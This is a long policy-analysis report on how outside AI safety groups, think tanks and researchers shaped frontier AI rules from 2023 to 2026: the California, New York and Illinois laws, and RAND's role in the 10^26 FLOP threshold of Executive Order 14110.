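# What AI safety organizations that do not build frontier models have won in policy

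## The organizations, the policies and how influence can be judged

AI safety organizations study the risks of advanced artificial intelligence and try to get governments and companies to reduce them. Some of this work happens inside the companies that build the most capable systems, but much of it happens at advocacy groups, think tanks and universities, which can change how models are trained or released only through persuasion or law. Since 2023 the US government has issued an executive order on AI, the UK and US have set up bodies to test advanced models, the European Union has published a code of practice for developers, and California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on the most powerful systems. Groups that do not build such systems took part in all of this, but so did politicians with their own motives and the companies themselves, so people disagree about how much of the result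 the groups can claim.

A frontier developer is a company, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta or xAI, that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models. An outside organization is an advocacy group, think tank, research institute or academic team that works on AI safety but doesn't train frontier models. This definition doesn't depend on who funds the organization, so an outside organization may not be independent of the developers.

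### Who the outside organizations are

Four advocacy groups have sponsored frontier AI bills in California, which means they helped develop a bill and campaigned for it. Encode is a youth-led nonprofit. The Secure AI Project works on legislation to reduce severe risks from advanced AI. Economic Security California Action is an economic policy group that campaigns on several issues, including AI. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund is the lobbying affiliate of the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit in San Francisco.

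The think tanks mostly write for officials and seldom run campaigns. RAND has done research for the US military and government since the 1940s. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), at Georgetown University, studies technology and national security. The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) began at Oxford and publishes research on how governments might regulate advanced models. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS) is a defense-policy institute in Washington, and the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace is a foreign-policy institute that also works on AI.

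Individual researchers are another type, and governments often recruit them by name. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, asked three people to lead a study of how the state should approach frontier models: the Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, the Berkeley dean Jennifer Tour Chayes, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of the state's supreme court. Cuéllar was also Carnegie's president at the time, so the types overlap.

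Few people do this work full time, at least at state level. *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* (Moses, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, repeats an estimate that the equivalent of 15 full-time staff work on AI safety in California legislation.

### Training compute and FLOP

Several of the measures apply only to models above a certain size, defined by training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The unit is the floating-point operation (FLOP), such as one addition or multiplication of two numbers with decimal points. FLOP is easy to confuse with FLOP/s, the number of operations a chip performs each second. The law-review article *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* compares training compute to the distance a car has traveled, which would make FLOP/s the car's speed.

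American AI laws repeatedly use a threshold of 10^26 FLOP, or a hundred trillion trillion operations. A chip that performs 10^15 operations a second, roughly the peak speed of a leading AI chip in 2023, would take about 3,200 years to reach that total, and ten thousand such chips at full speed would take about 116 days. The Illinois law of 2026 covers anyone who trains, or starts to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations, and reserves some duties for developers with annual revenue over $500 million. American Legal Blogger describes the New York and California laws as similar in scope.

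A compute threshold is the amount of training compute at which a legal duty begins. Lawmakers like thresholds because a developer can estimate compute before training starts, and because a high threshold exempts universities and small companies. But compute is only a rough proxy for danger. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* recommends using a threshold as a filter that triggers closer scrutiny, and having a way to update it, since better algorithms have the same effect as doubling the compute budget about every nine months. There is also no agreed way to count compute. Estimates usually cover only the final run of a model's main training phase, whereas the EU's AI Act also counts later steps such as fine-tuning, which adapts a trained model to particular tasks.

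### What a sponsor does in California

In Congress, a bill's sponsor is the legislator whose name is on it. In California, that legislator is called the "author", and the sponsor is whoever brought the legislator the idea or the language (Micheli, 2024, *Frequently Asked Questions about Sponsored Bills*). The California State Senate's *Glossary Of Terms* defines a sponsor as the legislator, private individual or group who develops a measure and advocates its passage. According to the same glossary, the legislature's own lawyers, the Legislative Counsel, draft all bills, so even text that a sponsor wrote goes through them.

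Committee staff name a bill's sponsors in the analysis they write before a hearing. This is a strong custom, not a statutory requirement, and the bill itself does not list them. Senator Scott Wiener was the author of SB 53, the frontier AI law that California enacted in 2025. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) names Encode, the Secure AI Project and Economic Security California Action as its sponsors. When staff wrote that analysis in April 2025, the bill protected whistleblowers and planned a public computing cluster. It did not yet require developers to publish a safety framework, a document on how they assess and limit catastrophic risks. A sponsor listing is therefore good evidence that a group worked on a bill, but it does not reliably show which clauses of the final act the group wrote.

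It is also vague how much work a group must do to count as a sponsor. When the public broadcaster KQED asked several lobbying groups about this, a labor federation described working closely with a bill's author and running a public campaign, while an anti-tax group said that "sponsorship means we take ownership". KCET's *Do California Lawmakers Actually Write Our Laws?* warns that the listed sponsor may not fully show who wrote a bill.

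Outside groups commonly sponsor bills in Sacramento, including AI bills. Kroeger's *Groups as Lawmakers* (2022), which covers 1993 to 2014, found that 40% of the bills legislators introduced had an outside sponsor, as did more than 60% of those that became law. KQED's *Bills Sponsored in Sacramento by Outside Groups Usually Become Law* reported a 67% success rate for sponsored bills in the 2013–14 session, compared with 43% for all bills. Sponsored bills were still more likely to pass when Kroeger compared them with otherwise similar unsponsored ones. However, experienced groups presumably pick bills and authors with good prospects, and this kind of comparison can't fully account for that.

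Kroeger also found that legislators carry fewer group bills as they gain experience. Hertel-Fernandez's *Who Passes Business's "Model Bills"?* studied bills that a pro-business policy group drafted for state legislators across the country, and similarly found that lawmakers relied on outside drafts when they lacked the time and resources to write their own. Few legislators have staff who can draft rules for frontier models, so outside help probably matters more for AI than for familiar subjects, though this is an inference from studies of other fields.

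### The measures, 2023 to 2026

Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025 on the basis of agreed amendments that were not yet in the text (Morrison Foerster, *New York Enacts the RAISE Act Regulating Frontier AI Models*). The final version was signed in March 2026 (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026). Illinois was the third state to enact such a law, and Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, describe it as the first to require a yearly independent audit. Moses lists the California measures of 2026.

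| Date | Measure | What it is |
|---|---|---|
| October 30, 2023 | US Executive Order 14110 | Federal order on AI with the first compute threshold; President Trump revoked it on taking office in 2025 |
| November 2023 | UK and US AI Safety Institutes | Government bodies that test advanced models and research their risks |
| June 13, 2024 | EU AI Act | European law with its own compute threshold |
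| September 2024 | California SB 1047 | Frontier safety bill that the legislature passed and Newsom vetoed |
| July 2025 | EU code of practice | Voluntary document that developers can follow to show they comply with the AI Act |
| September 29, 2025 | California SB 53 | Law on safety frameworks, incident reports and whistleblowers |
| December 19, 2025 | New York RAISE Act | Frontier safety law; final version March 27, 2026, in force January 1, 2027 |
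| July 6, 2026 | Illinois SB 315 | Frontier safety law, in force January 1, 2027; audit duty from 2028 |
| 2026 | California SB 813 and AB 1405 | Voluntary scheme of state-approved auditors, and a register of AI auditors from 2029 |
| September 18, 2026 | California Executive Order N-9-26 | Order to speed up the audit laws and draw up recommendations on mandatory checks |

### Four tests of influence

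Political scientists have tried for decades to measure what lobbying achieves. Dür (2008), in *Measuring Interest Group Influence in the EU*, adopts an older definition of influence as a causal relation between what an actor wants from a decision and the decision itself. Nobody can observe that relation directly, but researchers can check dates, statements, drafts and final texts. They can then apply four tests, none of which is reliable alone: whether the outsider's proposal came before the rule (timing), whether decision-makers used or credited it (credit), whether the rule would probably have come anyway (counterfactual), and how much of the proposal survived (survival).

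Timing is the easiest test to apply and proves the least. If a group published an idea only after the rule appeared, that publication cannot be the rule's source. But a group that published early may have had no effect, or may have written down what others were already saying. Think tanks also take ideas from one another, and *Think Tanks' Dirty Little Secret* presents eight case studies on the problem. The test can also miss real influence when a group sends a draft privately and publishes later or never. Looking only at votes can miss influence too, because the decisive moment may come well before any public fight. *Does Lobbying Affect Bill Advancement?*, a study of three state legislatures, found that lobbying strongly predicted which bills reached the agenda but did not win votes on the committees that heard them.

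Credit is stronger evidence when it is specific and the person giving it has no reason to flatter, though usually there is a reason. Drawing on earlier surveys of the field, Dür reports that interest groups tend to claim impact while officials insist that nobody outside swayed them. Think tanks have a motive to claim influence because such stories attract funders and staff, according to On Think Tanks' *Not influential but useful*. In private, some are more modest. The head of one Canadian think tank told Abelson that measuring its policy impact was "virtually impossible" (*Think Tanks by the Numbers*). A group may even play down its role to avoid provoking opponents into organizing.

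*Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California's world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (California Governor's Office, 2025) presents the law as a response to the report by Li, Cuéllar and Chayes, whom the governor had appointed. It does not mention the three sponsoring organizations. Someone who read only this announcement would conclude that the sponsors did nothing, while the committee analysis alone might lead a reader to credit them with the whole law.

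Even a formal citation can be weak evidence of influence. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) cites an analysis of 854 federal rules from 2017 to 2023, in which about two-thirds of agencies' citations to public comments came with no change to the binding text. The analysis suggests that agencies cite comments they reject to build a record that will stand up in court. Stronger evidence would be a passage from an outsider's draft that appears in the rule, together with an official's explanation of why it was adopted.

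The counterfactual test comes closest to what influence means, but it has the least evidence behind it. It is hard to show that a rule depended on one organization, because the government may already have wanted it, the public may have demanded it, or several groups may have pushed for it and succeeded without any one of them. Writing in the Stanford Social Innovation Review in 2011, Steven Teles and Mark Schmitt compared two huge American campaigns, one for health care reform and one for limits on carbon emissions. The campaigns used similar methods, but health reform became law in 2010 and the climate bill never reached the Senate floor. Teles and Schmitt thought the difference might be mainly luck. In their view, no successful campaign is the work of a single organization.

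Beating industry does not prove that a group was influential. Dür, Bernhagen and Marshall (2015), in *Interest Group Success in the European Union*, found business less successful overall than citizen groups in EU lawmaking, so an outside group's win over companies is not in itself remarkable. A group that fails to get its rule may still have had influence by blocking a worse one, which leaves no trace in the final text.

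To judge whether a proposal survived, a researcher can compare it with the final rule clause by clause. A match doesn't prove influence, because a group that asks for what the government already intends to do will score perfectly. The result also depends on how success is measured. Suppose the strictness of a rule runs from 0 to 10 and no rule yet exists. One group asks for 10, another asks for 3, and the legislature enacts 3. Measured by the distance between the law and each group's request, the modest group got everything it wanted and the ambitious one missed by 7. Measured by how far the law moved toward each request from the starting point, both gained 3. Legislators may also have settled on 3 because the demand for 10 made it look moderate, in which case the ambitious group was responsible for much of the result. *Measuring Lobbying Success Spatially* (2014) confirms with European data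 that findings about who succeeds depend on whether the researcher accounts for the "reversion point", the policy that would apply if no new decision were made.

Counting clauses also ignores how much each issue mattered to the group. Dür gives the example of a group that wins on 20% of the issues and loses on 80%, but still did well if the 20% were the ones it cared about. Enacted text can also be removed later. Teles and Schmitt would judge advocates partly by whether a reform lasts, and they point to the US tax reform of 1986, which later Congresses undid bit by bit.

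Dür advises combining methods whose errors run in opposite directions. Tracing a decision step by step tends to understate influence, because private conversations are often missing from the record and a strict researcher treats missing evidence as a lack of influence. Comparing what organizations wanted with what happened tends to overstate it, because coincidence can look like success. If both methods give the same answer, the conclusion is fairly safe, but Dür has no rule for deciding between them when they disagree. There are also very few frontier AI cases, and most involve measures that passed. Bills that outside organizations backed and that died in committee get far less study, so any tally of famous measures will make the organizations look more effective than they are.

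## Three views of what outside organizations can achieve

People who follow these measures disagree about how much they achieved and who deserves the credit. Advocates such as Encode say that outside organizations can win binding rules without building models. Anthropic argues that a safety-minded organization gains influence by building frontier models. A third, less unified group of critics thinks that the measures achieved little or that others were responsible for them.

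### Outsiders can win binding rules

Sneha Revanur founded Encode at 15. In a 2026 interview with the careers nonprofit 80,000 Hours, the host asked whether she could have shaped the California and New York laws better as a legislator's aide. Revanur replied that Encode, as a sponsor of SB 1047 and SB 53, was present for much of the bargaining over the bills' text.

Revanur's main example is internal deployment, meaning a company's in-house use of a model, whether or not it is released to the public. Industry lobbyists wanted to remove this from SB 53. Revanur says it stayed in mainly because Encode bargained hard, and the law now gives employees a secure channel for warning the state about such risks. She thinks California might still have passed a frontier AI law without advocates who knew the subject, but a rather different one. Her claim is fairly modest, since it concerns a clause and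 not whether the law would exist, but she is an interested party describing private meetings.

The host also suggested to her that SB 53 was an easy win, since it was weaker than SB 1047 and new models had already alarmed legislators. Revanur called these critiques fair, and added that the governor's expert report supplied the core of SB 53 and that the sponsors had to bargain away mandatory third-party audits. But she treats the two bills as one campaign. SB 1047 passed the legislature, and the effort built a coalition and a working relationship with Senator Wiener's office. The bill also drew so much attention that Governor Newsom appointed the experts after vetoing it. Economic Security California Action's *Victory! Governor Signs SB 53, Demonstrating Government Action to Make AI Safe* (2025) likewise describes the signing as the end of a multi-year campaign led by Wiener and the three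 sponsors. Advocates can call almost any defeat groundwork after the fact, but this account can at least be checked against the dates of the veto, the expert report and the amended bill.

Legislators have their own reasons to want outside organizations as allies, since these groups can supply expertise and have no model to sell. The New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law* (2025), a press release from the two legislators who carried the RAISE Act, says they passed it despite lobbyists and venture capitalists who spent millions to kill or weaken it. One of them, Assemblymember Alex Bores, said that "we should be in charge of the future, not a handful of AI giants". A legislator who takes that position can't easily rely on a large AI company for advice. Holden Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic, conceded in a 2025 interview with Wiblin that neutrality is a large part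 of what nonprofits have to offer.

Outside organizations can also draw on the authority of scientists. When Wiener expanded SB 53 in July 2025, Encode AI (2025) published supporting statements from Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who are two of the most honored researchers in the field and don't work for frontier developers. Thomas Woodside of the Secure AI Project presented the bill as a way for the public to see how companies secure their systems.

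Revanur argues that a workforce as small as the estimated 15 full-time staff in California can be enough, because a few specialists can organize much larger groups. Encode says it led five open letters against a proposed ten-year federal ban on state AI laws in 2025, and that these represented more than 150 organizations and 850 parents. The allies included religious conservatives, actors, musicians and mothers who blame AI companions for their children's deaths. Revanur admits that people with such different aims unite more easily to oppose a policy than to support one, so their success in blocking the ban is weaker evidence that they can win new rules.

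She is also relaxed about Leading the Future, a political committee that opposes most AI regulation and had raised $125 million for the 2026 elections. She thinks the cryptocurrency industry could buy influence because few voters cared about cryptocurrency, whereas AI is becoming an issue voters notice. But she also describes campaigns that Encode lost to industry lobbyists despite making a careful case.

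Revanur puts more weight on the capacity to regulate that well-resourced states are building than on the text of the laws, since many companies were already publishing safety plans voluntarily. Those states could use that capacity quickly if the federal government does nothing. She also thinks each law makes the next one easier to pass, because a governor can see that another governor signed one and got credit for it. In Congress, the groups fighting preemption can refuse to accept any federal law weaker than what the states already have.

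Her method for picking proposals, however, gives the companies a large role. Encode looks for something that a couple of developers already do voluntarily, then tries to make it compulsory for all of them. In its press release, Encode says that SB 53 "codifies voluntary commitments" by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic. If outside organizations do best by writing company practice into law, the companies that set the practice also have a good deal of influence.

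### Influence comes from building at the frontier

Anthropic originally made a different argument. Its *Core views on AI safety* (2023) justified building large models mainly by the needs of research. Some dangers may appear only in very capable systems, and some safety methods work only on large models, so researchers need such models to study them. The document treated influence on governments mostly as a last resort. If safety turned out to be close to impossible, Anthropic would gather the evidence and "sound the alarm".

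By January 2026, influence on policy had become part of Anthropic's everyday case for building frontier models. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), the document that Anthropic uses to shape its models' values, calls the company's strategy "a calculated bet". It argues that if powerful AI is coming regardless, it is better to have safety-focused developers at the frontier than to leave it to others. It adds that sales of Claude pay for research on frontier models and let Anthropic have more impact on "policy issues and industry norms".

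The best-documented way this happens is by example. In September 2023 Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, a safety framework of conditional promises. For example, if a model became able to help someone make biological weapons, the company was supposed to add stricter safeguards. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months. California, New York and the EU code later took up the idea that developers should write and publish such documents, and Anthropic (2026) says the principles behind the voluntary versions helped inform these early policies. *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a commentary from outside the company, also credits Anthropic with getting the idea into SB 53 and the RAISE Act.

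An existing practice appeals to legislators because opponents can hardly call it unworkable. The forum post *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* describes the hope that governments with the will to reduce AI risk would treat voluntary practice as a floor and build on it. Where governments lacked that will, voluntary practice might be the best anyone could get. Anthropic's *The Need for Transparency in Frontier AI* also supports legislation because companies could otherwise stop disclosing as their models became more powerful. That worry is plausible, since according to the same outside commentary, Anthropic's 2026 revision dropped its own commitment not to release potentially unsafe models in cases where a competitor has already released one.

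A frontier developer also knows things that outsiders don't. Companies increasingly use their strongest models internally before anyone else gets them, and an advocacy group can't warn the public about a model it has never seen. Leicht, in *Anthropic Against Itself*, argues that in this situation a developer willing to blow the whistle on a critical risk "could make all the difference". But Leicht thinks Anthropic makes this role harder for itself by also campaigning for particular policies. A company's warning is easier to dismiss when the company is also promoting a bill.

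Another view is that outside organizations can draft bills, but those bills become law only when some frontier developer agrees to them. Before SB 53 became law, Anthropic endorsed it, while Chris Lehane of OpenAI argued against state-by-state rules. When opponents say a bill will wreck the industry, a legislator can point to a frontier developer that is willing to comply with it. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei, says that the company helped pass SB 53, the RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315.

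Karnofsky makes a broader case for working on companies before governments. He co-founded Open Philanthropy, a large grantmaker that paid for campaigns on farm animal welfare. Advocates asked grocers and fast-food chains to promise to sell only cage-free eggs, and a handful of protesters was often enough to get them to agree. By his rough estimate, companies have kept about half of those promises, maybe more. In a legislature, by contrast, people fight over every line. Karnofsky would similarly like AI companies to develop cheap safety measures that competitors will copy and regulators can later require. He still thinks the world can't reach a low level of risk without government policy.

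The obvious drawback of this strategy is that another strong competitor may speed up the race to build dangerous systems. Karnofsky replies that many developers want to race anyway, and that if Anthropic dropped out, they would be delighted and hire from the same pool of talent. He discloses that he is married to Anthropic's president and has a large financial stake in the company. These ties don't make his argument wrong, but they are a reason to trust his judgment of how rivals would behave somewhat less.

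Anthropic's own review of its record is mixed. It had hoped that when a model crossed a danger threshold, the evidence would persuade governments and other companies to act. But its researchers often couldn't tell whether a model had crossed the threshold, so they had only a weak case to present. It also says that government action has been slow and that safety has won little support at the federal level so far. A university or a company well behind the frontier could also have published a safety framework or endorsed a bill. So to show that building frontier models helped it influence policy, Anthropic would need evidence that officials listened because of its models and sales.

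Building frontier models may also limit what an organization says. Joe Carlsmith, a lead author of the constitution, wrote in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (2025) that no developer, including Anthropic, has an adequate plan for building superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. Carlsmith thinks no private company should be in a position to impose such a risk on everyone. A commenter replied that many Anthropic employees seem to agree, but that the company's lobbying does not appear to reflect that view. On its *Policy* page, Anthropic makes the milder claim that industry alone should not govern AI.

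### The wins are hollow, or someone else's

Critics in the technology industry think frontier AI laws regulate the wrong thing. Collin McCune, who runs government affairs at the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, said that SB 53 puts startups at a disadvantage and that states should police harmful uses instead of telling engineers how to build. *California Builds AI Regulatory Regime*, a newsletter article that quotes him, similarly argues that rules should cover applications, because nobody knows what a general-purpose model will do until someone applies it.

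Some go further and allege regulatory capture, in which a regulated company gets rules that serve its own interests. David Sacks, who was advising the White House on AI, made this charge against Anthropic in October 2025 and blamed the company for much of the states' rush to regulate. A large developer that already publishes safety documents pays almost nothing extra when a law requires them, while a new competitor has to hire lawyers and safety staff. The outside organizations then look like useful allies of the large developer, whatever they intended.

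The design of the laws weakens part of this charge. SB 53 requires a safety framework only from developers that have more than $500 million in annual revenue and train models above the compute threshold, and few startups are close to either threshold. OpenAI's opposition is also hard to reconcile with the claim that the law was written to benefit big developers in general. The charge is more plausible against one company than against the industry, and it would be stronger if legislators lowered the thresholds.

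Some civil society groups that work on discrimination, labor and surveillance object that talk of catastrophe uses up the limited time of legislators and journalists. On this view, safety organizations have won attention, but have drawn it away from other people's problems. Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and two colleagues argued along these lines in March 2023, in response to an open letter that called for a pause in training the largest models. They said the letter's focus on hypothetical risks distracted from harms already under way, such as the exploitation of workers.

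Encode's history gives the complaint some support. Revanur started it out of concern about biased and unreliable algorithms, with criminal justice as the leading example, and now worries most about systems that are too capable. California's 2025 session offers evidence on both sides. Around the time that Newsom signed SB 53, he vetoed SB 7, which would have made employers tell workers and job applicants when AI was used in decisions about hiring or firing. But in less than a month he also signed laws on chatbots that harm minors, on labels for AI-generated media, and on liability for what autonomous systems do, so the focus on catastrophic risk did not shut out all other AI legislation. A fair test would compare how bills like SB 7 did before and after the safety organizations arrived, and one session can't provide that comparison.

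Many safety advocates think the wins are real but fall far short of what the danger requires. Moses notes that California law sets no standard that a frontier model must meet before release. Companies write the required disclosures themselves, and Moses says their risk reports consistently understate threats. The maximum fine under SB 53 is also small, at $1 million, which is at most 0.2% of a year's revenue for a company large enough to face the framework duty. A commenter on Moses's post doubts that even binding safety requirements would do much, arguing that the next few models probably won't be the dangerous ones, so what matters is slowing down training.

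Jurkovic, a researcher whose median forecast for superintelligence is perhaps early 2028, thinks most nontechnical safety work won't produce results fast enough. In many of the scenarios that worry him, avoiding catastrophe takes a pause or a drastic slowdown within 6 to 12 months. Illinois's audit duty begins in 2028, around his median date for superintelligence. He still wants more people to lobby California for a pause or to press the companies directly, which makes sense only if outsiders have some leverage.

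Hardly anyone defends the existing rules as sufficient. Revanur agrees that SB 53 is not enough, and Amodei says the same of transparency measures generally. His explanation is that nobody knew in 2023 and 2024 what form the risks would take, so detailed rules would probably have missed them. He now wants mandatory third-party testing and a government power to block dangerous releases. The dispute is over whether a weak law leads to a stronger one. The host of the 80,000 Hours interview suggested that SB 53 might have lowered the standard for everyone else. Revanur answered that the Illinois legislature had just passed the audit requirement that California dropped, and that asking for too much too early, as SB 1047 may have done, can delay progress. Her approach needs several years of legislative sessions, and there may not be that much time if Jurkovic's forecast is right.

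### Four questions that divide them

The disagreement is about who originated the rules, whether developers' consent determined which ones passed, how independent the outside organizations were, and what effect the rules have had. Few of the people involved have made explicit predictions, so the predictions in the table are inferred from their arguments.

| View | Origin | Developer consent | Independence | Effect |
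|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outsiders can win | Important clauses appear first in outsiders' drafts and reports | Some measures pass with no developer's endorsement | Outsiders fight for clauses that developers resist | Companies do new things, and later laws are stricter |
| Building at the frontier counts most | Laws copy what companies already do | Bills pass when a developer endorses them and fail when none does | It matters little, since outsiders succeed alongside a developer | Rivals have to match the leading company |
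| Industry critics | Large developers or their allies supply the rules | Companies that gain from a law endorse it | Money and staff tie outsiders to those companies | Startups bear the cost, with little gain in safety |
| Groups focused on present harms | People worried about catastrophe set the agenda | Developers accept frontier rules more readily than rules on jobs or discrimination | Safety groups share the developers' picture of the risk | Rules on present harms stall |
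| Safety critics | Outsiders write strong clauses that disappear before passage | Developers consent only to what doesn't slow them down | Groups that need access soften their demands | Companies publish more, but delay no release |

The advocates and Anthropic could both be right about the origins of different clauses. The safety framework looks like company practice turned into law, while Encode may have had more influence on the coverage of internal deployment.

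Developer consent distinguishes the three views most sharply, because a single frontier law passed over every developer's opposition would refute the view that at least one of them has to agree. A law that passes with a developer's support is harder to interpret. The developer may have endorsed the bill because it expected the bill to pass anyway, in which case the endorsement is evidence of the outsiders' success. OpenAI backed the Illinois bill after opposing third-party audits in California. Revanur attributes the change to dissent among OpenAI's employees, pressure from outside groups and the failure of its earlier strategy. If she is right, OpenAI's consent was partly the result of outside pressure. It therefore matters whether a developer endorsed a bill before or after the votes were secure.

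An organization's independence depends on more than its funding. Revanur kept her public criticism of OpenAI measured during a dispute in 2025, partly because Encode would have to deal with OpenAI's lobbyists in every state. People also move between outside policy work and developers. Anthropic has announced that Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, who co-led California's expert report, will be its chief global affairs officer. Neither fact shows that a developer dictated anything. Better evidence would be a case where an organization took a position that hurt a friendly developer, or avoided a position because it would.

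The laws' effect is hard to measure because, as Revanur points out, several companies were publishing safety plans before any law required it. A researcher who counted the frameworks published in 2026 would credit the laws with much that was already happening. The effect should be easiest to see in duties that companies had not taken on voluntarily, and at the companies that had done the least. Even a real change might not last, since Congress could still override the state laws.

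## Where the 10^26 FLOP reporting threshold came from and what became of it

The 10^26 FLOP threshold that the state frontier AI laws share first became US policy in Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed on October 30, 2023. RAND had been proposing thresholds of this kind to Congress since April of that year. Few details of AI policy have such well-dated records, so the threshold is a good starting point for tracing who originated the rules.

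### From testimony to executive order

Jason Matheny, RAND's president, testified to a Senate subcommittee on cybersecurity on April 19, 2023. In *Artificial Intelligence* (Matheny, 2023), he proposed requiring companies to report large computing clusters, training runs and trained models under the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the U.S. president direct private industry for national defense. His examples of "large" were more than 1,000 AI chips for a cluster, 10^27 "bit operations" for a training run, and 100 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) for a trained model.

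On June 22 Matheny took nearly the same proposal to the House Science Committee. His written testimony, *Advancing Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (Matheny, 2023), kept the figures for chips and parameters but changed the one for training runs to 10^26 operations. The committee's copy omits the superscript and prints "1026", but the hearing transcript, *Artificial Intelligence* (House Committee on Science, Space, and Technology, 2024), records Matheny saying "over 10 to the 26th operations". This time the proposal did not name the Defense Production Act.

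The threshold may have hardly changed when it went from 10^27 to 10^26, because the two figures use different units. Chips work on numbers of a fixed length, often 16 or 8 bits, and US export rules of the time multiplied a chip's speed by that length. Counted the same way, 10^27 bit operations would be about 6×10^25 operations on 16-bit numbers, or 1.25×10^26 on 8-bit numbers. This is a guess, because Matheny did not explain the unit.

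The example figures also differ a lot in how much they would cover. OpenAI's GPT-3, from 2020, had 175 billion parameters and so would have counted as a large model, but training it took only about 3×10^23 operations, some 300 times fewer than Matheny's figure for a large training run.

In July 2023 the number appeared in *Frontier AI Regulation*, a paper by a much larger group. Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) argued that governments should oversee models that might have dangerous capabilities, and in an appendix they discussed how a regulator could identify such models before anyone trained them. One simple option was to cover any broadly capable model trained with more than a certain amount of compute, "for example, 10^26 FLOP". They made no definite recommendation. They also suggested exempting models below that level, so that small companies and universities would know the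 rules did not apply to them.

Some of the 24 authors worked for the companies that such rules would cover. Four listed OpenAI as an employer, two Google DeepMind, one Microsoft and one Cohere For AI, the research arm of another model developer. A Harvard researcher did the work as an OpenAI contractor. Three of the six lead authors came from OpenAI or Google DeepMind. The remaining authors were at:

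- policy and research institutes: GovAI, CNAS, Brookings, the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, the Centre for International Governance Innovation, Convergence Analysis, the Collective Intelligence Project and the Andrew W. Marshall Foundation
- universities: Cambridge, Harvard, Toronto, Virginia, Washington and UCLA
- a law firm, Akin Gump

People at frontier developers helped write one of the earliest public documents to contain the 10^26 figure, so the idea did not come only from outsiders. The authors stated that their employers did not necessarily endorse the paper.

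It is also unclear whether RAND used the number first. Matheny's June testimony predates the paper by a few weeks, but a draft of the paper was discussed at a workshop before publication and may have circulated before he testified. Both may also have picked up a figure already going around among a small group of specialists.

Other outside organizations made similar requests. On July 20, Fist, Depp and Withers (2023) urged the White House to set technical thresholds for frontier models and to track the data centers that could train them, in *Response to OSTP "National Priorities for Artificial Intelligence Request for Information"*. Fist, who was at CNAS, also co-wrote *Frontier AI Regulation*.

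RAND testified to Congress again in September, when Jeff Alstott, a senior information scientist there, appeared before a Senate subcommittee. The testimony, *Preparing the Federal Response to Advanced Technologies* (Alstott, 2023), made six recommendations, including a requirement to secure models trained with more than 10^26 operations against theft. Alstott described such models as several times larger than any AI system then in existence. The executive order issued six weeks later included the same figure.

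| Date in 2023 | Document | Large cluster | Large training run | Purpose of the training figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 19 | Matheny, Senate testimony | 1,000 chips | 10^27 bit operations | Reporting under the Defense Production Act |
| June 22 | Matheny, House testimony | 1,000 chips | 10^26 operations | Reporting, with no law named |
| July | Anderljung and colleagues | — | 10^26 FLOP | Identifying models that may need regulation |
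| September 19 | Alstott, Senate testimony | 10,000 chips | 10^26 operations | Security requirements |
| October 30 | Executive Order 14110 | 10^20 operations a second | 10^26 operations | Reporting under the Defense Production Act |

### What the order required

Section 4.2 of the order, as printed in the Federal Register (2023), gave the Secretary of Commerce 90 days to start requiring reports from companies that were developing, or intended to develop, "dual-use foundation models". These are broadly capable models that could seriously threaten security or public health, for example by helping a non-expert make a biological weapon. The companies had to report:

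- their current and planned training, and how they protected it from attackers
- who owned and held the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), and how they protected them
- the results of red-team tests, in which people deliberately try to get harmful behavior out of a model

Until the government issued its own guidance on testing, companies had to include in their reports any tests they had run of a model's ability to help with biological weapons, attack software, influence events, or copy itself. Anyone with a sufficiently large computing cluster had to report its location and computing power.

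The order told Commerce to define which models and clusters the rule should cover and to keep that definition up to date. Until Commerce issued its definition, the threshold was 10^26 FLOP. Models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA, had a lower threshold of 10^23.

The order required a company to disclose its test results but not to get the government's permission before releasing a model. Paul Scharre pointed out in CNAS's *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use* (2023) that the order left open what would happen if officials thought a company's safety measures were inadequate.

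### How much of it RAND wrote

In September 2024 Ted Cruz, the senior Republican on the Senate Commerce Committee, wrote to Matheny demanding an account of RAND's role (Senate Commerce Committee, 2024). According to the letter, Matheny had acknowledged that RAND helped the White House draft the order, while a RAND spokesperson described the help as initial recommendations for some provisions. Cruz also cited a Politico report that RAND staff, including a senior information scientist (Alstott's title), supplied "substantial" written drafts and worked especially on section 4.

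Cruz and RAND both had reasons to slant their accounts. Cruz accused the administration of using AI rules to control speech, and the order looks worse if a private organization wrote it. RAND presents itself as nonpartisan, so it had good reason to make its part sound small. But both agree that RAND gave the White House recommendations before Biden signed the order, which is decent evidence that it was involved. Without the drafts, it is impossible to judge how much of RAND's wording ended up in the order.

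RAND's access is easier to explain because Matheny and Alstott had both worked at the White House, on the National Security Council and in the Office of Science and Technology Policy. They had left the government by 2023, but they knew the offices that write such orders and what those offices can use.

Cruz's letter also claims that the order "captures all six" of Alstott's recommendations. The two texts do not support this.

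| What Alstott recommended | What the order did |
|---|---|
| Operators of clusters above 10,000 chips report them, secure them and check who is running very large computations | Required reports, but only for clusters about five times larger. Set no security standard for them. Planned customer checks only for foreign users of US cloud services |
| Developers protect models above 10^26 operations from theft | Made developers report their protections, with no minimum standard |
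| Independent assessors check frontier models before, during and after training, and unsafe models can be held back | Made developers report their own test results. Provided no independent assessor and no power to stop a release |
| A safe harbor lets companies and government share safety problems | Nothing comparable in the safety provisions |
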